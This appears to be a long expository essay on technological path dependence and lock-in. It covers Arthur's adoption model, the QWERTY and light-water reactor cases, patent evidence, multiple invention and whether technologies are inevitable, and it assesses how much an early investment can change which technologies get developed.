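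Lock-in was much harder to undo than to prevent. In another set of runs, the researchers waited until A had two-thirds of a market of more than 2,000 buyers, then made B ten times as appealing in itself and A a tenth as appealing. A stayed locked in every time. By then it led by at least about 670 buyers, and that lead was worth 6.7 units to each buyer, compared with the original preference of 0.6. A change ten times larger did dislodge A, so the lock-in was a matter of degree. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) argue in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* that a third influence besides the market and the technology, such as political decisions, could also break it.

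A technology might survive where its users are close together. *Technology and Culture* (Leydesdorff, 2001) simulates buyers who first look at what their four nearest neighbours have, and consider the whole market only if those neighbours are evenly split. Clusters of the losing technology were still visible after about 250,000 purchases, but they eventually vanished because new buyers at their edges kept choosing the winner. *Heterogeneity vs. externalities in technological competition* (Dalle, 1997) found that the outcome depends on how varied the adopters are compared with how strongly neighbours influence them, and that it changes abruptly from one pattern to another.

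The feedback can also run out. If use could never add more than $9 million to the value of a station, no town would build the design it liked less, and both designs would survive. Arthur made this point about learning that levels off. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel switched off the increasing returns in their simulations after lock-in, and the market moved back towards an even split. They concluded that lock-in lasts only while increasing returns continue. The old equipment may last longer than that.

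### Foresight and expectations

Arthur's buyers take the best option available on the day and ignore how the technologies might improve. This can lead to a bad result even without chance events. Suppose all towns are alike. The first station of A is worth $11 million and gains $1 million with each one built, while the first station of B is worth $8 million and gains $2 million. The first town builds A, which makes A better for the second, and no town ever builds B, even though B would have been worth more from the fifth station on.

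If someone had paid for two stations of B at the start, the next would have been worth $12 million, and every later town would have built B. Paying for only one would not have changed what later towns built. Because nothing in this version is random, an early investment changes the probability that later towns build B by either 0 or 100 percentage points.

The towns might have agreed to share the cost of those first two stations, but later towns were not yet there to contribute. Arthur suggested giving the first users of a technology a limited right to compensation from later ones, or having the government pay for the early trials. Government funding would be harder if nobody knew in advance that B would improve faster.

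*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) found that rational expectations about what later buyers will choose can make lock-in more likely. Someone buying a telephone, for example, benefits from the people who will join the network later as well as from those already on it. If A is ahead, a buyer who prefers B expects most newcomers to join A, and so switches to A at a smaller lead than if only present users counted. If this reduced the lead needed for lock-in from 10 purchases to 5, each early purchase would raise its technology's chance of winning by ten percentage points instead of five.

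Early purchases might even become irrelevant if everybody came to believe that the trailing technology would win. Krugman (1989), in *History vs. Expectations*, studied this using a trade model in which adjustment is costly. In the model, the economy's parameters determine whether past events or beliefs about the future decide the outcome. In a market where beliefs decide, a credible promise to build ten stations could matter more than building one.

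### Sponsors and new alternatives

Nobody owns either technology in Arthur's model, so nobody cuts its price to win early customers. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel note that a sponsor would move the barriers, as the $2 million subsidy did in the example. If both technologies had sponsors who offered the same discount, the discounts would cancel out and leave the odds unchanged. If only B had a sponsor, a small public investment in A might be worth very little, because the sponsor could respond with a bigger discount.

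In the model, both technologies are also on sale from the beginning. If instead only A is available for the first six purchases, B starts six behind and has a 20% chance of winning. If only A is available for the first ten, no one ever buys B. An investment that only makes A available earlier can therefore determine which technology wins. This would not necessarily hold if the later rival were much better, as the simulated breakthroughs showed.

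Finally, technologies in Arthur's model improve only through use, so B doesn't improve while it goes unused. If research elsewhere would improve B anyway, the lead that A needs to shut B out grows over time, and an early purchase of A shifts the odds less than the formula implies.

### Telling influence from quality

*Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves that a record of who adopted what and when is not enough on its own to estimate the strength of the feedback. For any model in which early success causes later success, there is another in which a fixed underlying quality, or "talent", leads to exactly the same predictions about the record.

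In a Pólya urn, each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, the chance of drawing red, red and then blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. In a second model, A has a fixed appeal, equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and each adopter independently chooses A with that probability. If red stands for choosing A, the chance of the same sequence is again 1/12, and the two models also match on the probability of every other sequence.

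The two models predict very different effects from an early investment. In the urn model, paying for one extra adoption of A at the start raises A's expected final share by 17 percentage points. If A's appeal is fixed, the same payment adds one adopter and changes nobody else's choice. To tell which model is right, researchers need cases in which a technology got its early lead for reasons unrelated to its quality.

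## How strong has the effect been in practice?

Quality and influence are also hard to separate in funding records, because a technology that looks promising to one generation of funders will often look promising to the next. Suppose half of all new technologies are promising, and each generation of funders backs 80% of the promising ones and 20% of the rest, regardless of what the previous generation funded. Of the technologies that got early funding, 68% will also get later funding, compared with 32% of the others. The gap is 36 percentage points, even though early funding had no effect on later funding.

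Historians try to get round this problem by finding out why a particular technology got ahead. Economists look for early investments that had an outside cause, such as a war, follow the same firms for many years, or set up small markets in a laboratory. The histories are better known, but they are a biased sample, because early leads that lasted, such as the QWERTY keyboard's lead of 150 years, attract more attention than those that disappeared within ten.

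### The QWERTY keyboard

David argued that QWERTY won largely by accident and then kept better keyboards out. As Puffert summarises the argument, QWERTY's inventors chose the layout partly to reduce jamming on an early machine that soon went out of use, while some of their rivals arranged the keys for speed. Early typing schools then gave QWERTY its lead, and by the time Dvorak's keyboard arrived in the 1930s, typists and offices had invested too much in QWERTY to change.

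The belief that keeping QWERTY was a serious loss rested mainly on a wartime experiment by the US Navy, which reported that faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard would repay the cost of retraining within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was the worse keyboard. In *Typing Errors* (*Reason* magazine, 1996), they say they searched several national libraries for the Navy's report before getting a copy from a group of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont.

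The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard and gave 18 others extra training on QWERTY. The Dvorak group's speed rose by 75% and the QWERTY group's by 28%, but the Navy measured the two gains differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with their last, but compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with that of their last four, which hid some of their improvement. Correcting the starting point alone would nearly double the QWERTY group's gain. The Dvorak group also started at only 32 words a minute, below the Navy's standard, so they had plenty of room to improve. Dvorak owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and reportedly ran the experiment.

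Later tests were much less favourable to his keyboard. The General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, announced a test in January 1956 and decided within months to keep QWERTY, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

| Study | Typists who switched to Dvorak | Typists who stayed with QWERTY |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 75% faster after 83 hours | 28% faster, measured differently |
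| General Services Administration, 1956 | Back to their old speed after well over 100 hours | Improved faster than the Dvorak group from then on |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 2.6% faster after 104 hours | No comparison group |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | At 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours | No comparison group |

Estimates of how much faster a fully trained typist is on Dvorak's keyboard also vary. Ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put the advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Puffert prefers ergonomics specialist Donald Norman's estimate of about 10%.

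Suppose a typist needs 100 hours to get back to the old speed and then becomes 10% faster. The typist makes up the lost time after 1,000 hours of typing, perhaps a year's work in an office. With a gain of 2.6%, it takes more than 3,800 hours. But spending those 100 hours practising on QWERTY would also have brought some improvement. Of the three later tests, only the 1956 test accounted for this, and its results were against switching. Puffert, who is otherwise sympathetic to David, accepts that the cost of switching would outweigh the benefit.

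It is less clear how QWERTY first got ahead. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that machines with other layouts sold in large numbers and that people could type very fast on them. In February 1889 the *New York Times* reported that Thomas Osborne had typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on one such machine, the Caligraph. Most early buyers were offices that did not yet employ typists, so a manufacturer with a better keyboard could have trained people to use it. Since the surviving manufacturers all came to make QWERTY machines, Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that the other layouts had no real advantage.

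Puffert replies that they give no evidence that manufacturers offered such training while QWERTY was becoming dominant, whereas David did show that independent schools and manuals were teaching QWERTY. Manufacturers could have moved to QWERTY because the layout was better or because their customers wanted the layout that typists already knew.

Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, argue that the layout was a deliberate and efficient design rather than an accident, and that its makers' use of intellectual property rights helped to conceal the source of its advantages. If they are right, QWERTY's early lead owed much to its quality, which makes it a poor test of what a lead can do by itself.

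However, a layout that suited the machines of the 1870s may not suit computers, which have no type bars to jam. Software has made changing the layout almost free, yet few people have changed it. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as further evidence that the alternatives offer little. David's account would also predict this if the main obstacle is having to relearn how to type, which software doesn't remove.

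### Three degrees of path dependence

David and his critics were partly arguing about different things. David's main claim was that history had determined which keyboard people use. Liebowitz and Margolis wanted to know whether markets make mistakes that somebody could profitably correct, and in 1995 they divided path dependence into three degrees to isolate that question. Applied to the two power station designs, the degrees are:

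- **First degree.** Early events lead the country to design A, which is as good as B.
- **Second degree.** Design B turns out to be better, but nobody could have known this in time, or switching would cost more than it is worth.
- **Third degree.** Design B is better, people know it, and switching would be worth the cost, but the country stays with A.

Liebowitz and Margolis regarded only third-degree path dependence as a market failure. They doubted it was at all common and said nobody had demonstrated an example. David replied that the category was incoherent, and Puffert adds that David did not explicitly claim in his original article that QWERTY belonged in it.

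The effect on later development can be equally large in the second and third degrees, so the distinction between them matters less to somebody choosing an investment today than in a debate about markets.

Britain's coal wagons, which remained very small until the mid-twentieth century, may come closest to the third degree. Puffert reports that Scott estimated larger, modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut their operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% on the investment. Van Vleck had defended the small wagons because they allowed small deliveries and so saved on road haulage, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from this.

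The railways could not simply replace the wagons, because collieries and others owned many of them. Regulations required the railways either to carry these wagons at set rates or to pay the owners heavy compensation. The savings would also have been small until most of the old wagons were gone. The change came only after the Second World War, when the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries. Whether this was a third-degree case depends on what it would have cost to change the regulations earlier, which Scott did not estimate.

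### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear reactors need a coolant to carry away heat and a moderator to slow down neutrons so that the chain reaction keeps going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Early alternatives included heavy-water reactors, whose water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and gas-cooled reactors.

The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that light-water reactors became dominant for reasons that had little to do with their merits as a source of electricity. The US Navy had developed them for submarines. During the Cold War, the United States wanted to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear technology quickly, so it adapted the submarine design for power stations without waiting to find out which design was best. Engineers then gained experience with light water, which made it the sensible choice for the next reactor.

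*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) cites Cowan's evidence that heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs and were probably safer. Private companies nevertheless invested in the design the Navy had already developed, and the other designs fell behind. Canada was the exception and still uses heavy-water reactors.

The case is valuable because the early lead probably didn't depend on which design would make the best power station. A navy chooses a reactor for reasons that have little to do with the price of electricity. According to both Cowan and an article in Nuclear Engineering International, factors outside the technology largely drove the choice.

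According to the same article, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. They had an early lead but lost it, which suggests that a small head start was not enough and that light water won because a powerful government backed it heavily. An investor with less money is unlikely to get similar results.

It is also hard to say how good the alternatives would have been, because they never received as much development as light water. Cowan gave scientific and engineering reasons to think that some might have overtaken it if they had. Canada's programme shows that heavy water could work, but not what the design would have cost after a worldwide effort as large as light water's.

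Where reactors became more expensive with experience, falling construction costs cannot explain why light water stayed ahead. Its advantage would have had to come from something else, such as trained staff, established suppliers or regulators who were used to it. Cowan's argument for persistence does not depend on which of these mattered most, but a funder hoping to help a different design would need to know.

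Electric cars, which lost to petrol cars early on, are a similar case. Gans notes that people knew for decades that petrol cars caused more pollution before any large switch to electric ones began. Lock-in may have delayed the switch, but batteries were also heavy and expensive for most of that time. How much each contributed is not clear from the history alone.

### Car makers' patents

Records of individual firms' inventions can help separate such explanations. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) examined car patents held by 3,412 firms and individuals between 1986 and 2005. They classed patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and those for internal combustion engines as dirty. To exclude minor inventions, they counted only those patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan,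 which left 6,419 clean patents and 18,652 dirty ones from 1978 onwards.

For each firm and year, the study related the number of new patents to the firm's existing stocks of clean and dirty patents, the stocks of other firms in the countries where its inventors worked, and fuel prices in its markets. A patent's weight in the stock falls by 20% a year. The study also adjusted for lasting differences between firms and for events that affected all firms in a given year.

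The table gives their main estimates as elasticities. For example, an elasticity of 0.31 means that 1% more of the item in the left column is associated with about 0.31% more new patents.

| | New clean patents | New dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's own clean patents | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Firm's own dirty patents | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Other firms' clean patents | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Other firms' dirty patents | −0.17 | 0.15 |
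| Fuel price | 0.97 | −0.57 |

On these figures, a firm with twice the stock of dirty patents would produce about 47% more new dirty patents and 10% more new clean ones. Its past dirty patents would therefore shift its new work towards dirty technology without reducing its clean inventions. When Aghion and colleagues looked separately at patents for fuel efficiency, these seemed to account for the increase in clean patents, although the estimate was imprecise. However, firms tended to produce fewer clean inventions when other firms nearby had more dirty patents.

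Suppose a firm produces patents at a steady rate and a one-off grant raises its stock of clean patents by 10%. If past patents had no influence on new ones, half of that increase would be gone in about three years, because patents count for less as they age. With an elasticity of 0.31, losing half would take between four and five years. For dirty patents, with an elasticity of 0.56, it would take seven or eight. If every firm's clean stock rose by 10% at once, so that firms also learned from one another, half the increase would be gone in about eight years. In all these cases the effect eventually disappears, as it did in the example where each government's choice influenced only the next.

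This conclusion depends heavily on the statistical method. As a check, Aghion and colleagues also used an older method, which gave elasticities of 0.88 for a firm's own clean patents and 1.07 for its dirty ones. With an elasticity of 0.88, half the increase would remain after nearly thirty years, and with 1.07 the increase would grow over time. They suspect that the older method does not fully remove the lasting differences between firms, in which case a firm's permanent preference for one technology would be counted as an effect of its past patents.

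Even the lower estimates may not be purely causal. The study's strongest evidence concerns fuel prices, because fuel taxes change at different times in different countries and affect firms according to where they sell. No similar outside event changed how many patents the firms already held. A firm that hired an excellent battery engineer in 1990 might produce more clean patents that year and again five years later, even if the first patents didn't cause the later ones.

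Aghion and colleagues then projected their results forward from 2005. With fuel prices unchanged, the total stock of clean patents stayed below the dirty stock until well after 2030. With a permanent 40% rise in fuel prices, the clean stock caught up in 2020. They also ran the projections with the patent stocks held fixed, so that new patents no longer led to more. The gap was then narrower without the price rise, but the price rise did much less to close it. This suggests that the feedback from earlier patents favored dirty technology while prices were unchanged, but helped clean technology catch up once prices rose.

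The industry's actual record also shows that a large lead can shrink. Firms filed a tenth as many clean patents as dirty ones each year in the 1980s, but 60% as many by 2005. Public spending on research may have contributed little to this change. Aghion and colleagues found no detectable effect of research subsidies on clean patents, although the subsidies were associated with more patents for fuel efficiency. Most of the money had gone to energy efficiency rather than to more radical alternatives.

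### American research in the Second World War

Wartime research is a more direct test of public funding, because a government at war chooses technologies for their military use, not their peacetime prospects. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, through which the US government made one of its largest ever investments in applied research. They collected data on all the inventions the office funded and examined what followed.

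The funding created clusters of technology firms across the country and increased the number of high-tech start-ups and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s, 25 years after the war. Gross and Sampat also found that the programme permanently shifted American innovation as a whole towards the technologies it had funded. Their explanation is that firms and researchers benefit from being near others in the same field, so a cluster attracts newcomers and keeps growing.

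This is good evidence that a government can influence what people develop decades later, but it is harder to say how much of the growth would have happened anyway. The office had good reason to give contracts to laboratories that were already strong, and strong laboratories tend to grow. The government also continued to fund military research during the Cold War. Those later contracts are part of the effect of the first investment only if laboratories got them because of their wartime work.

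The programme's size also matters, because it funded many laboratories and technologies at once, and each new cluster could draw on staff, suppliers and knowledge from the others. A grant to a single laboratory might have a smaller effect, even relative to its cost, because it wouldn't create a cluster.

### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides which product is better and which gets a head start, so researchers don't have to guess at either. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan studied competition between platforms this way. Platforms are products, such as auction sites, whose value depends on who else uses them. In sixty rounds of competition, their subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had a substantial head start, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). A summary from Hossain's university,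 HKUST (2010), concluded more broadly that the market always goes to the better platform.

Bozzo, writing on an economics blog, objected that the experiment left out the conditions that produce lock-in in Arthur's model. The payoffs depended on what other people chose in the same round, not on how many had chosen a platform before, so a head start did not raise a platform's later payoffs. It was as if a government had built ten stations of design A and the eleventh still cost as much as the first. The order of arrival could not affect the outcome either, because every round had two people of each of two types.

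The objection is a good one, but the experiment still tested whether people can abandon a worse product when each stays with it only because they expect the others to stay. Hossain and Morgan's subjects did so in small groups, where switching was easy and they had repeated chances to try, but millions of typists would find it harder to switch together.

Even this result may be fragile. Heggedal (2012), in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, first reproduced it, with subjects moving almost perfectly to the better platform. Heggedal then raised the payoffs for failing to settle on the same platform. The increases were small enough that standard methods still predicted the same choice of platform, but the tendency to choose the better one disappeared.

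Hossain and Morgan later ran experiments with Dylan Minor in which groups of four or eight people chose between two platforms. Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* reports that players converged on one platform even when the two were identical. People may therefore gather on a single platform more reliably than they gather on the best one.

Bozzo thought an experiment closer to Arthur's model was feasible. In such an experiment, the experimenter could give one technology an extra early adoption in half the trials and see how much more often it won in those trials.

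### Persistence, inferior winners and the size of the effect

Strong evidence shows that early choices can last. Railway gauges and keyboard layouts have outlasted the machines they were made for, and the wartime research clusters outlasted the programme that created them by decades. These cases do not show that early leads usually last. Betamax video recorders went on sale before VHS ones, but VHS won, partly because its tapes could hold a full game of American football. Suppliers and shops then backed VHS because they saw others doing so, and the feedback came to favour the later entrant. In personal computing, DOS replaced an earlier operating system, CP/M, and was later replaced by Windows.

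Changed conditions can also end a lock-in that competition could not. Puffert describes work by Cowan and Gunby on farmers who control pests with predatory insects. The method often fails if neighbours spray, because their chemicals drift and kill the insects. A whole district therefore tends to settle on one approach. But some districts switched after a new pest arrived or an old one became resistant to the chemicals.

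There is much less evidence that clearly inferior technologies win and stay in use. QWERTY may reduce typing speed by anywhere from nothing to about 10%, and nobody knows how good the alternatives to light water reactors would have become. The coal wagons were much worse than the available replacement, but the law and divided ownership hindered the change. Habit and compatibility alone can probably keep a slightly inferior technology in use, but one that people know is much worse probably needs other protection.

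The size of the effect is the least certain part of the evidence. None of these studies directly estimates how much an early investment changes the chance that a technology is developed later, but the patent figures allow a rough calculation for a single firm. If the firm's next patent is equally likely to be clean or dirty, doubling its stock of dirty patents would raise the chance of a dirty one from 50% to about 57%, or to about 66% under the older statistical method.

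A change of seven to sixteen percentage points is substantial, but a firm would have to invest heavily to double its stock of patents. The calculation also assumes that the past patents caused the difference, and it covers only what one firm invents. If another firm would have made the same invention a year later, the effect on the technology available to the world is much smaller.

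## Would the technology be developed anyway?

If somebody is certain to develop a technology by a given date, investing in it now cannot raise the chance that it exists by then. Some writers think this is true of most important technologies, at least over a long enough period. On their view, an investment can make a technology arrive sooner but cannot change whether it is ever developed.

### The case for inevitability

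The philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward the most careful version, which he called the technological completion conjecture. He suggested that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) accepts that research funding can bring some capabilities forward. He expects the neglected ones to arrive anyway, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding make the direct route very easy. If nobody funds power station design A for a century, a single engineer might then be able to develop it, even though it would have taken a national programme in the first decade.

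Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go much further. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and the same way, whatever anyone chooses now. Bans and subsidies would change only the dates. They apply this to AI that replaces human workers entirely, which they expect people to build because it would be far more useful than AI that only assists them. (The essay ends by inviting software engineers to join their company and speed this up, so they have an interest in the conclusion.)

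An investment has no lasting effect on which technologies people develop if all of the following are true:

- Inventors will find the technology independently once they have the necessary knowledge.
- They will get that knowledge whatever happened earlier.
- They will arrive at the same technology, and not just at something that serves the same purpose.
- Nobody can hold it back for good.
- Research and development will continue for long enough.

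Bostrom's conjecture does not include the third claim, and it takes the fifth as a condition. Barnett and colleagues need all five.

### Simultaneous invention

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones at the US patent office. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. Such examples are easy to find, but they do not show how often different people independently develop the same technology at about the same time.

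Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, looked for other people who had worked on each of about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970. Potter found other plausible efforts for 105 of them (55%). In 72 cases (38%), more than one effort succeeded or came close. These shares varied little between decades or types of invention.

Most important inventions also seem to come soon after they become possible. In an analysis described in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), Potter used the AI model Claude to work out how early people could have made each of a wide range of inventions. Powered flight needed a light but powerful engine, so it was feasible from the late 1880s at the earliest, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. But the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came much later than they could have.

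Ordinary discoveries are far less likely to be made independently by someone else. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure how often this happens. In a 1966 survey, 1.2% of scientists said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In a study of protein structures, 2.9% of the structures had more than one independent discoverer. Clancy estimates that other inventors independently repeat at most about 8% of patented inventions over the following decade, though he puts little weight on that figure.

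These rates imply very different effects from an investment. Suppose investing now is certain to produce a technology and, if we don't invest, somebody else has a fixed chance h of developing it each year. Without our investment, the chance that nobody has developed it after T years is (1 − h)^T, so our investment raises the chance that the technology exists by then by the same amount.

| Yearly chance that somebody else develops it | Effect after 20 years | Effect after 100 years | Effect after 200 years |
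|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (Clancy's figure for patents) | 85 points | 45 points | 20 points |
| 2.5% (typical scientific result) | 60 points | 8 points | Under 1 point |
| 10% (an important, obvious target) | 12 points | Almost none | Almost none |

Clancy uses the 10% only as an illustration, but more people do work on problems that look important. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the main body of human knowledge is robust but its finer details are not. He thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance nobody sees until afterwards. Potter's list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of multiple invention, although Potter calls this weak evidence.

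Both kinds of study miss relevant cases. A list of historic inventions cannot include the ones that nobody made. On the other hand, records miss people who would have succeeded but gave up when they heard that somebody else was ahead. *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard describing how he dropped a set of questions for this reason.

The table also assumes that the yearly chance never changes. Clancy points out that it might rise as people build up related knowledge, or fall as researchers move on to other things. Suppose it starts at 10% for design A but drops by a fifth each year as engineers turn to design B. Then there is about a 60% chance that nobody ever develops A, and an investment now has a permanent effect. Bostrom would reply that A keeps getting easier to develop, so the chance should eventually rise again. That seems right for a capability people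 still want, but they may have little reason to want A once they have B.

### Shared knowledge

Bell and Gray both knew what electricity could do. Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, argues that cases like theirs show that the world could have managed without a particular inventor, but not that it could have managed without the knowledge the inventors shared. He therefore asks whether other cultures would eventually have developed the light bulb if the West had never discovered electricity, and his answer is basically no. He thinks that without the West, humanity would probably never have had digital computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors.

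Mokyr thinks chance can affect whether a technology is developed and used at three points. People may never acquire the relevant knowledge of nature, they may acquire it but never turn it into a working technique, or they may have the technique but choose another. One of his examples of unused knowledge is barbed wire, which earlier societies could have made but apparently nobody thought of until the nineteenth century.

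Nobody can rerun history without the West, but wars have partly separated groups of scientists who started with the same knowledge. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations going to the other side's work fell by 85%. The two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year and did not fully converge after the war. Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different fields during the Cold War. When the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, he learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems.

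The Second World War offers evidence on the other side. Kelly cites the physicist Spencer Weart's finding that six teams, working in secret in four countries, each discovered the formula for the critical mass of a nuclear chain reaction. If one team had missed it, the others would still have found it. However, all six had started from the physics of the 1930s, and four of them largely ignored the formula as merely theoretical.

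Mokyr's objection matters less when deciding whether to fund design A today, because rivals already have the knowledge behind it. It matters more when funding basic science, whose results may become the knowledge that later inventors share. Even then, a two-decade delay in one field, though long for a company, is almost nothing on Bostrom's timescale.

### Isolated societies

Societies with no contact provide a test that does not depend on shared knowledge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both societies had irrigation, rectangular street grids, currency and the concept of zero.

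Kelly tried to measure this kind of similarity. The archaeologist John Troeng had listed 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in three regions, and 22 of the innovations also arose in the Americas. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which they appeared in each region. The correlation was 0.93 for the three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 would mean an identical order.

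Part of this agreement was unavoidable, since nobody can make textiles before learning to work with thread. The list also leaves out anything that only one or two regions developed, so it can't show how much the regions differed. Kelly describes one such technology, the blowgun. Hunters in the Amazon and in Southeast Asia separately invented it, along with similar poisoned darts and the same odd shooting stance, but by Kelly's account nobody else did.

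Societies can also discover technologies in a similar order but at very different times. If two societies both discover pottery before metalwork, one may still take a thousand years longer to discover metalwork. The evidence from isolated societies therefore supports the idea that people with similar needs tend to find similar basic techniques. It is little help in predicting how soon they will find them, and it covers tools much simpler than a nuclear reactor.

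### Capabilities and designs

Bostrom's conjecture is about basic capabilities, such as producing large amounts of electricity, so it does not imply that anyone will build design A. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg notes that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He does not consider this a real objection to the conjecture, because a civilisation could still do everything important without those machines. But it is a serious problem for the claim that a particular design is bound to be built.

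Kelly, who believes strongly in inevitability, makes the same distinction. Historians have listed 23 people who invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison, with different filaments, wires and voltages. Kelly thinks the electric light bulb was inevitable but the details of Edison's were not. The inventor Danny Hillis told him that thousands of people may think of an invention, but only about one in ten gets through each stage from the idea to a working device, so only one may be left by the time it is ready for the market.

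Getting something to work once is also easier than getting people to use it. The Technium, Kelly's website, treats these as two senses of "inevitable". Almost anything a determined tinkerer can build will eventually exist as a prototype, but few such things will be widely adopted.

Typewriters and nuclear power may therefore have been inevitable even if QWERTY and light-water reactors were not. Clancy reaches a similar position in a longer essay, *Are Technologies Inevitable?* He argues that path dependence is strong because there are many possible combinations of ideas, people explore them haphazardly, and some get an early lead by luck, but that it has limits because the useful combinations may be few and many routes lead to the same facts about nature. He expects policy to strongly influence the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but expects the major types to be developed eventually.

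### If development stops

Bostrom's conjecture would be false if some capability were possible in principle but no amount of effort could achieve it, or if people could develop it but never did. The conjecture could also be true but irrelevant if development stopped too early, as it would if humans went extinct or civilisation collapsed and never recovered.

Suppose that in each century there is a 10% chance that development stops for good and, if it continues, a 20% chance that somebody develops design A. If development could never stop, somebody would be certain to develop A eventually. Because it can stop, the chance is only about 64%. Developing A now would raise that chance by about 36 percentage points, and this effect would not fade.

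Sandberg worries that some possible technologies could end civilisation, and thinks we have been lucky that nuclear weapons need rare materials and expensive facilities. If such a technology arrived before people could protect themselves from it, the technologies that would have come later might never be developed.

### Restraint

Human cloning looks like a technology that people could have developed but chose not to. Most countries banned it after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, and the bans seem to have held. Barnett and colleagues accept that this appears to be a genuine counterexample, but they argue that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a real advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation.

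Barnett and colleagues explain the decline of nuclear power in the United States in a similar way. Countries can restrict it because coal, gas and hydropower can generate electricity at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They conclude that people can delay a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage, but cannot give it up.

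This is plausible, and Sandberg also thinks the cloning bans worked because few people wanted the technology. But it makes the original claim much narrower, because most technologies that governments and companies invest in have reasonable substitutes or pay off slowly. If public opposition could nearly end nuclear power in a large country, people have some control over where their electricity comes from.

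The reply could also become circular. If we treat a ban's success as evidence that the technology offered little advantage, no successful ban can count against the theory. A fair test needs a technology that people thought valuable beforehand, and blinding laser weapons come close to that. When countries agreed to ban them in 1995, the Red Cross believed that their production and spread were imminent. Sandberg reports that interest in them has since been low, although some countries have developed weapons that dazzle people and may partly avoid the ban. But a blinding laser hardly gives an overwhelming advantage, so this case does not refute Barnett and colleagues either.

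Sandberg concludes from a range of examples that bans can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. In the 1990s, for example, the US government could not stop encryption software from spreading over the internet. None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective.

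Refusing to fund a technology does less to stop it than banning it, because others may pay instead. In 1996 the US Congress stopped federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. Private funders kept paying for it, and some states provided money to keep researchers from moving abroad. But an obstacle can have effects even after it is removed. The US government has ordered some inventors to keep their patents secret for national security, and Sandberg cites evidence that fewer people built on those inventions even after the government lifted the orders.

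### Timing and order

An investment that changes only when a technology is developed can still be very valuable. If a vaccine prevents 100,000 deaths a year and funding brings it forward by ten years, the funding prevents a million deaths, even though the vaccine would eventually have been developed without it. Barnett and colleagues themselves want to hasten automation partly because they expect it to produce medical cures in time for people alive now.

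The order in which technologies arrive can matter too. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas. He also imagines a world where people developed space rockets before nuclear weapons and had settlements beyond the Earth by the time nuclear war was possible. Both worlds end up with the same technologies as ours, but many more people might survive.

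These histories are speculative, and technologies can't be developed in just any order. A telescope needs clear glass, and a telegraph needs electricity. But when neither of two technologies depends on the other, funding can change which is developed first. The strategy of differential technology development relies on this. The first technology may also shape the standards, regulations and public attitudes that apply to the second.

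### Whether differences fade or last

William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's essay on the long-run future, distinguishes contingency, which is whether something could easily have gone otherwise, from persistence, which is how long it lasts. The telephone has persisted for a century and a half, but it was not very contingent on Bell, since Gray was ready with the same idea. A subsidy that sells a few thousand extra cars may be highly contingent, but its effects may be gone in ten years. An investment has a large long-run effect only if its results are both contingent and persistent.

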